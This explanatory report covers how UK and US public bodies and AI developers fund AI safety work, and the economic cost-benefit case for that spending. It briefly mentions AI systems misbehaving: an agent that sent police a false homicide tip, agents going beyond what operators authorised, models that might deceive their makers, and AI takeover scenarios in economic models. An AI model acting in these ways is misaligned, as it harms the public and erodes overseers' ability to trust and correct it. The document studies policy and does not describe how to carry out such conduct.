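# How governments and AI developers justify and sustain AI safety programmes

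## What AI safety programmes are and who pays for them

An AI safety programme is a continuing, funded effort by a government or a developer to find, study or reduce dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments run these programmes through public testing bodies and research grants, and taxpayers pay for them. Companies that build AI fund their own programmes with money from investors and customers. The best-known public examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a smaller American centre inside the Commerce Department, which has been renamed twice since 2024. The main corporate programmes belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

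The word "continuing" excludes summits and one-off reports from this definition because nobody has to fund them again the following year, though either may lead to a programme.

### Models, training, compute and agents

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules that somebody wrote out. Training sets those numbers. The developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers or finished tasks. Compute is the processing power that training requires, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Running and testing a finished model also require compute.

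Engineers do not write a model's abilities into it, so the developer does not know exactly what a new model can do until someone tries it. This is the reason for evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are ordinary now, and the people who tested them have had to start again with each successor, which is one reason a safety programme has no natural end.

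Many developers now deploy their models as agents, which can plan and carry out a long series of actions in the real world without a human prompting each step. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, gives the example of an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake made along the way. Testers have to look at the whole sequence of steps, and there is still no standard process for doing so.

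### Public bodies and grants

The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip "governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. It is not a regulator, and it relies on developers to let it test models before release. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and more than £15 million for grants.

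Governments also use grants to fund researchers they do not employ. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes awards of £50,000 to £1 million for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Universities, start-ups, non-profit organisations and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, and the institute wanted cryptographers and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Because a grant has an end date, a government can promise one more easily than a permanent post, but it can also more easily let the funding lapse.

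The American centre does similar work with far less money. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and study whether hostile actors could use them to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The centre had taken its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported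 a plan to move three of its senior officials.

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that advises on how to measure AI systems. It had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments.

Large funding announcements need similar care, because governments combine AI safety with other spending. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for UK AISI. The same package included £60 million for a cyber shield that will use AI agents to defend British networks, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office put the Budget's new money at £500 million in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That total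 covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it funds the study of dangers from AI systems.

Public and private funding are also not fully separate. OpenAI and Anthropic are due to give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and UK AISI's testing depends on early access that developers supply and could withdraw.

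### Safety work inside developers

A developer's programme normally starts with a safety team, whose researchers and engineers look for ways the company's models fail and build protections against them. The team needs compute, as do colleagues training the next product, so a company may reserve a share of its chips for safety work. This share is effectively a budget, because salaried researchers without chips cannot run large experiments on large models, even though they can still write papers.

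Most frontier developers also have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. If tests show that a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the framework might require tighter security against theft of the model, and filters that block dangerous answers, before the company releases it. As long as it keeps the policy, the company has in effect promised to pay for future safeguards whose cost it does not yet know.

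Some developers also bring in independent evaluators to test their models or check their safety practices, although the developer can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. The total cost of these programmes is hard to establish. The British government publishes a yearly figure for its institute, but developers rarely publish a comparable one for their safety work.

### What the money buys

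Evaluations are the most visible product. UK AISI tests how far AI systems can help with cyber attacks, whether they can do AI research or copy themselves without human help, and how well they can manipulate people. Each test needs a realistic task, a way to score it, and enough compute to run it many times. The institute has made some of its taxpayer-funded testing software, including a tool named Inspect, free for others to use, so it also helps researchers outside Britain.

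Funding also goes to research into remedies. Besides alignment, UK AISI works on control, the study of how people can oversee an AI system and keep it within limits even if it does not behave quite as intended. Safeguards are protections for a particular model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or restricting what an agent can reach on a network. They need people to build them and different people to test them by trying to break them. Monitoring, which has to be paid for as long as the product is in use, means watching a system for signs of misuse or of an agent going beyond what its operators authorised.

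AI safety programmes depend on a small pool of skilled people. UK AISI's senior staff have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the institute says it designed itself like a start-up inside government. People who can do this work could probably earn more at a developer, so a programme can lose much of its ability to run tests even if it keeps its budget. The American centre has had departures and a long spell without a permanent director.

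### Starting, renewing and expanding

A government needs different arguments for starting, renewing and expanding a programme, but people often fail to distinguish between them in public debate.

The case for starting an AI safety programme rests on a forecast, because the programme has no record to examine. Advocates have to show that a danger is plausible and that no existing body is looking into it. A fairly vague worry can be enough. When the Biden administration told NIST to create its consortium in 2023, public concerns included jobs, intellectual property theft, misinformation and national security, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The sums at this stage are small, and officials can present the new body as a way to find out whether the worry is justified.

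A programme seeking renewal faces other questions: what it has found, whether the danger remains, and whether somebody else now does the work. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn raised the last question with the Associated Press, asking what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The government renewed UK AISI's funding in its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at once. The institute received £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then housed the institute, spread this as £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations".

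Governments can also keep a safety body but change its purpose. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and turned its attention to national security and crime. In 2026, NIST's consortium dropped "safety" from its name and added a focus on innovation and adoption, though it kept testing and chemical and biological security among its tasks.

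To justify expanding a programme, its supporters must show that the present team cannot do something important and that more money would let it. Evidence that AI is dangerous is not enough, because the obstacle might be a lack of access to models or of people to hire. Such evidence is not enough to justify renewing an institute's funding either, because the institute may do little to reduce the danger. In practice, events can strongly influence funders. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presented the extra £120 million pledged in October 2026 in the context of that year's security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

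Renewal is the hardest of these decisions to argue for, because the benefit is something that did not happen. Suppose that testers find that an unreleased model would help a beginner attack a hospital's computers. The developer repairs the fault and releases the model, and the public sees an ordinary product launch. A year later the finance ministry receives the next annual request for £60 million and observes that no hospital has suffered such an attack. The same would be true if the model had never been dangerous, or if the developer's own staff would have caught the fault anyway.

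The British institute has to justify its funding alongside programmes with more visible results. DSIT's spending table lists it with the Met Office, whose forecasts anyone can check the next day. DSIT also estimates that public research generates £8 of net benefits per pound on average, and says it will "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". That rule is reasonable for research in general but hard to apply to prevention, because the desired outcome is the absence of harm.

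A fault that testers find and a developer fixes leaves a record if the testers are allowed to publish it. The American centre gave up this evidence when it stopped releasing its reports in 2026. An existing institute, unlike a proposed one, also has staff and users who would object to its closure, so abolition may be less likely than slow decline under a flat budget.

Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the British institute's founding year, and Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) its latest move within Whitehall. The main dates are these:

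| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK establishes the AI Safety Institute | Associated Press |
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute and its consortium in place | FedScoop |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | ADS |
| June 2025 | Spending Review gives UK AISI £240 million | Civil Service World |
| Mid-2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | FedScoop |
| May 2026 | NIST drops "safety" from the consortium's name | The National |
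| 22 July 2026 | UK announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | CNA |
| 24 October 2026 | UK announces a further £120 million for AISI | HM Treasury |

### How the sums compare with the industry's

UK AISI's planned budget is about £60 million a year. The American centre receives $10 million, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British figure. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results and reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget in roughly an hour and the American centre's in about seven minutes.

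The comparison suggests that the industry could pay for much more safety testing at little expense relative to its spending, and that a public institute will not be able to outbid it for staff. It does not show how much testing there should be. The comparison is also rough, because capital spending goes on buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and much of that equipment serves ordinary cloud customers. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two public budgets exclude developers' own safety teams. The British figure also leaves out the computing facilities and early model access that the institute gets by other means.

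The cost of testing a model doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the cost of building it. Testing whether a model can break into a network may cost about the same whether the developer spent one billion dollars on training or ten, though long tests of capable agents do cost more. The right safety budget depends on how much harm the next few million dollars would prevent, which the ratio of total safety spending to total development spending doesn't measure.

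## The economic argument for spending on AI safety

Economists have a standard explanation of why companies might spend too little on safety, and a standard rule for how much is worth spending. Both are older than AI. The explanation is better supported than the numbers people have so far put into the rule.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company weighs the cost of a safeguard against the losses it expects to bear itself. If its AI system harms people who are neither its owners nor its customers, most of the loss falls on them, which economists call an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost sales. Society would gain a net $150 million from the safeguard, but the developer would lose $30 million, so a company that cares only about profit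 would leave it out.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have the least incentive to act where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One example it gives is intimate imagery made with AI without the subject's consent, which causes victims psychological and social harm. Liability law can make developers pay for some of these losses, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst catastrophes might leave no survivors to bring a claim.

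Published safety knowledge is a public good. If one laboratory publishes a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, every other developer can use it without taking anything away from the first. The laboratory pays the whole cost of the discovery but collects only a fraction of the benefit, so it has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such research has large upfront costs, and concludes that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research. The paper calls public grants essential and also considers compulsory insurance. If developers had to insure through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, they would in effect be buying into a joint venture on safety research. The public-good argument covers only knowledge that others can reuse, so it does not explain why a company would neglect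 to fix a fault in its own model.

Competition might explain that, since a developer that stops to test its model may lose to one that does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several formal models of this problem. In one from 2016, by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed.

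Competing firms sometimes hold back, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed from a full pause to the maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate regardless of what the firms do. When the firms are equally advanced and only slightly above the threshold, both can pause without government intervention. When they are far above it, both race. Under some conditions permanent racing is the only stable outcome, and even very fast safety progress does not rule it out. The firms would hold back in more cases if they counted everyone else's losses as well as their own.

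Competition can raise safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies a language model to several rival businesses, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice suffers reputational damage or penalties. Extra safety training reduces these losses and helps the agency win sales from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and collects only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. The model is a reasonable guide to chatbot failures that damage a business's reputation, since customers notice and can leave, but not to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, where the victims are not customers.

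The case for public money is strongest for preventing severe harm to third parties and for producing knowledge that everyone can use. A finance ministry can't work out how much to spend from these two points alone.

### The rule for how much to spend

The usual answer is to keep spending until the last dollar removes only a dollar's worth of expected loss. Let *x* be the amount spent, *p(x)* the probability of a catastrophe given that spending, and *L* the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens. The expected loss is *p(x)* × *L*. Society's total cost is the spending plus whatever expected loss remains, or *x* + *p(x)L*, and it is lowest where

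−*p′(x)* × *L* = 1

Here *p′(x)* is the change in probability from one more dollar of spending. It is negative because spending lowers the risk, so the left side, with its minus sign, is the expected loss that the extra dollar prevents. As long as that is more than $1, spending more pays for itself. If even the first dollar prevents less than $1 of expected loss, the best budget is zero.

Governments put deaths into *L* by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one death among them on average, rather than the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value either by asking people what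 they would pay or by looking at what they do, such as how much they spend on bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

A safety programme's average return cannot justify expanding it, because further spending may reduce risk by less. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 330 million people, and the government values each life at $10 million. If the first $1 billion of safety spending lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in a million, it prevents 330 deaths on average, worth $3.3 billion, so the government should spend it. If a second $1 billion lowers the probability by only one in ten million, it prevents 33 deaths on average, worth $330 million, so the government should not spend it. Together, the two would cost $2 billion and bring $3.63 billion of benefit,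 even though the second billion would lose $670 million.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. They argue that the method US agencies already use for road safety and pollution supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

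Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use published estimates to put the chance of one from these sources at about 1.85% over a decade. They then propose a package of measures for the US government costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and suppose it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate US regulators use, they are worth $646 billion.

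Most of these inputs are cautious and make the spending harder to justify. With the values Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The analysis also leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters. Even with the cautious figures, Americans who are already alive would receive about $517 billion of the benefit.

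The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley admit that they do not have room to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so the case would fail if the true cut were half the assumed size. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and pandemic measures for most of the rest. By the same arithmetic, the AI part alone would have to prevent a catastrophe in only about one world in 65,000 to break even, though the chapter has no separate estimate of what the AI spending would achieve.

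Voters have not demanded this spending, even though it looks like a good bargain, and the chapter's explanation is a collective action problem. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for one takes on a large share of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Countries face a similar problem. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

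### Jones's estimate for AI alone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of national income a selfish population should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, first compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) by reducing economic activity in response to Covid-19, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

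In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, which arrives once, at the end of a fixed period. The baseline has a 1% chance of extinction in ten years if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations have no weight. The best level of spending then comes out at 15.8% of GDP every year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

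| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
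| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, so concern for future generations increases the recommended spending but isn't needed to justify it.

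Even apart from the guesses behind them, these percentages need caution, because the baseline spending in the March 2025 version of the paper seems to cost more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of income, or roughly $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This appears to happen because the equations value a life at 180 years of consumption but count ten years of safety spending as a share of a single year's income. With both in the same units, the recommended baseline spending would be zero. The simulations use the same equations, so the table is better evidence of which assumptions matter than of how much to spend.

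A rougher estimate in the same paper is more defensible. It multiplies the risk (1%) by the value of a life ($10 million) and by the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, which Jones thinks is plausibly at least 0.01. The result is $1,000 per person, which Jones reports as 1.8% of GDP. That share is right if people pay the full amount in one year. Spread over ten years, it is $100 per person annually, or about $33 billion a year for the United States. That is still more than 3,000 times the budget of the American testing centre, but the whole figure depends on the guess of 0.01.

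### Why a 1% risk can justify giving up 10% of consumption

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrived at even larger sums by asking how much a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would give up to eliminate the danger completely. They did not consider what spending could achieve.

Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Four probabilities describe what could happen: that such AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that its goals begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). Either of the last two leads to extinction or something close to it, so

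*p(doom)* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. After a takeover that goes well, it grows at between 5% and 40% a year, depending on the version. The planner adds up the wellbeing from consumption in every future year, discounting later years and counting years after extinction as zero. Willingness to pay is the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, forever, to swap the risky future for a safe one.

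Growiec and Prettner assume a 1% probability of immediate misalignment and a 1% probability of a later failure that kills everyone after 50 years. Under these assumptions, the planner in their model would pay between 12% and 98% of consumption a year to avoid these risks, depending on growth and discounting.

In the model, avoiding a small risk is worth giving up a lot of consumption because being alive is valued so highly. The published figures imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years of today's consumption, so a 1% chance of losing every future year is about as bad as losing 11% of consumption in each of them. Economic growth and the later risk add a little more, which brings the total to 12%. Jones's figures imply that a year of life is worth less, about four and a half years of consumption, and using that value in the planner's model would cut the mildest result to about 6%.

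The result also applies only after an AI takeover, because the model starts at that point. Growiec and Prettner associate the two 1% parameters with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about extinction risk, but their illustration of his view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. A planner who held that view and had to pay in advance would pay about 0.06% of consumption in the mildest case, rather than 12%.

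Even so, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption each year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, if growth after takeover were 30% and the discount rate 3%. A more risk-averse planner would choose not to build transformative AI unless the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

### Whether a programme would deliver the benefit

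That conclusion also depends on whether the spending would reduce the danger. A patient who might pay everything they own for a cure would still be right to refuse a drug that does nothing. Similarly, the planner's willingness to pay measures the value of removing the danger, but a real government can only buy particular tests, grants and salaries.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the American testing centre justifies its $10 million annual budget by saving an average of one American life a year. That means lowering each American's annual risk of death by about three in a billion. Nearly any optimistic estimate of the centre's work meets that threshold, but so would an optimistic estimate of a useless programme's work, because nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

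Published guesses about the effectiveness of safety spending differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 1% of a year's US GDP, about $280 billion, would lower the risk of extinction by roughly 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package would reduce risk by about 20 times as much per dollar. The two estimates cover different dangers, so they need not agree, but neither comes from measuring a programme. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

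The probabilities are also guesses, and Growiec and Prettner list estimates of extinction risk from below 0.01% to above 95%. Shulman and Thornley, who rely partly on surveys of AI researchers, point out that answers in one earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. They reply that the estimates do not have to be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify spending. This is persuasive for a small research budget but much less so for spending several per cent of GDP, since even in Jones's model, lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best budget to zero. Governments cannot avoid the problem by refusing to estimate the risk, because a decision to spend nothing also depends on an assumption about how large it is.

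Discounting matters most for distant dangers. A 7% discount rate halves the value of Shulman and Thornley's package, but the package still passes a cost-benefit test. In Growiec and Prettner's case with two 1% parameters and 30% growth, willingness to pay falls from 96% of consumption at a discount rate of 0.2% to 18% at 5%. Learning more about AI will not bring people to agree on a figure if they disagree about how much the next century matters.

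Funding can also grow faster than a programme can use it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The number has certainly grown, but a government that multiplied its safety budget by 100 would spend much of the first few years' money on bidding up salaries. Compute and training grants can absorb some of it sooner. The delay is a reason to increase spending steadily rather than suddenly, unless the danger is arriving quickly, and none of the three calculations accounts for it.

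Safety measures also overlap. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered pathogens that safer laboratory research and an early-warning network would each halve. The first one adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the second would remove only 0.25.

If the total budget is fixed, AI safety spending has to do more than pass a cost-benefit test. Its last dollar should also achieve as much as it would elsewhere. Pandemic prevention is a strong competitor. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which would make it worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They can estimate the frequency of such pandemics from history, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. The best argument for AI safety here is that it has received little money,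 so the cheapest and most useful work may still be undone. Shulman and Thornley put total spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, but the British institute's budget alone is now close to that, which weakens the argument.

### The value of information

Evaluations partly address the complaint about invented probabilities, because they can replace a guess with a measurement. Their benefit, called the value of information, is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the people making it see the evaluation's result first.

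A hypothetical new model has a 10% chance of giving serious help to criminals, which would cause $1 billion of harm. A safeguard that prevents all of the harm costs $200 million. Without a test, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because the expected harm is only $100 million. A perfect test would let the developer install the safeguard only when the model is dangerous, at an average cost of $20 million. The test is therefore worth up to $80 million, even though it has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Its value falls to $40 million if it misses half of the dangerous models, and to zero if the developer would ignore the result.

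A testing programme can defend its budget without proving that it prevented a disaster. It can point to decisions that its results changed, such as a delayed release or an added safeguard, if the original decision was on record. A finding that a planned safeguard was unnecessary also has value, since it frees money for something else.

The prospect of learning more does not always justify delaying a commitment to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled how a developer divides its chips and found that committing a fixed share to safety before knowing how well the research works is only slightly worse than waiting to find out, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

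Tests can also show that a programme is too large. If well-designed evaluations repeatedly showed that new models gave criminals no real help, the expected loss would fall, and so would the right amount to spend on preventing it. A testing body has a conflict of interest in reporting this, because reassuring results weaken the case for its own budget.

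## The reasons governments and companies give in public

Ministers and executives usually defend safety spending by citing national security, public trust, growth, science or influence abroad, and less often the need to prevent a catastrophe. They rarely use the two strongest economic reasons, which are that AI can harm outsiders and that safety research produces knowledge everyone can use. A reason that persuades a finance ministry to pay for one kind of safety work can also give it grounds to cut another.

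| Reason given | Work it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Tests for help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons | Work on bias and harm to consumers; open publication |
| Public trust and adoption | Tests whose results reassure users | Findings that alarm users; dangers the public has not noticed |
| Growth | Safeguards that make AI easier to sell and use | Safeguards that delay a product |
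| Scientific knowledge | Basic research, and tests that find nothing wrong | Anything that requires someone to act on the results |
| International influence | Expertise that other governments want | Useful work that earns no credit abroad |
| Protection from catastrophe | Research on dangers that have not yet appeared | The whole budget, if officials stop believing the forecast |

Of the reasons given in public, trust and growth are the furthest from the economic argument. Companies gain when customers trust their products, so they have their own reason to pay for safety that earns this trust. A government could still justify some spending, because one developer's accident might put people off every developer's products. But if the government only wanted more people to use AI, an advertising campaign might cost less.

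### Britain: from avoiding surprise to protecting growth

When the Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute's mission was to minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This is close to the value-of-information argument, because it commits ministers to finding out what new models can do, even if the findings are reassuring.

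Labour won the election of July 2024 and put growth first. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, presented AI as almost indispensable to achieving the highest sustained growth in the G7. A month later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days before that announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but that is an inference from the dates.

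In March 2025 the renamed institute opened its first grant fund, worth £5 million. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* argued that research would make AI more secure and so raise public confidence, which would lead people and businesses to adopt AI and boost the economy. The government offered no evidence that the research would raise confidence. Few people deciding whether to use a chatbot will have heard of a £200,000 grant for monitoring autonomous systems, and bad news from such a project could put some people off.

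The research had changed less than the language used to describe it. The fund covered misuse and the protection of critical infrastructure, but also human oversight of autonomous AI systems. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, still described alignment and oversight as key open questions in "technical AI safety".

As Labour Chancellor, Rachel Reeves promised "the fastest AI adoption in the G7" in the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. By October 2026, under John Healey, HM Treasury was saying that the economic gains "will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes similar wording from the Budget itself.

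Taken literally, the Treasury's claim is false, because Britain already has some of the gains. According to the same press release, AI helps NHS clinicians analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month and has cut the average wait for a follow-up CT scan from 6.3 to 5.6 days. A claim that is easier to defend is that a serious attack could destroy some of the gains, or frighten investors and users enough to slow the rest. This claim fits the cost-benefit rule, but it supports cyber defence more directly than it supports research into whether a future model might deceive its makers.

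Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave other reasons that autumn. He warned that failures of autonomous systems could become far more serious, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also argued for public control. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* quotes him rejecting the view that Britain should "give it to the tech barons". That argument supports keeping expert testers on the public payroll, although they still depend on mostly American developers for access.

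techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) gives international influence as a reason to support the institute. The trade body, which had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget, called it one of Britain's "most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem". That reason holds as long as other countries value the institute's findings.

### The United States: from safety to standards and innovation

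The American institute began in 2023 with a mission to lead national efforts on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained, without giving an example, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He was justifying his own centre with the same reason he had called a pretext when others gave it.

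Lutnick told CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours tests whose results officials can show to a sceptic, such as a model breaking into a practice network. It disadvantages research on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, even though early warning would be most valuable there.

CAISI also had to check foreign systems for hidden backdoors, oppose other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help secure "US dominance of international AI standards". Other countries therefore have a reason to doubt what it reports about their companies' models. Lutnick also made CAISI the main government contact for industry and asked it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Officials who must do both may be tempted to go easy on American products.

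Groups asking Congress for money used similar language. In an April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, software companies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. They argued that the money would maintain America's technological edge, build public trust and improve the science of measuring AI systems. The word "safety" appears only in the name of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The groups mentioned protecting the public from harm, but not catastrophe or extinction. They did not explain their choice of words. They may have wanted to suit a committee with a Republican chair, and some of them may care most about competitiveness.

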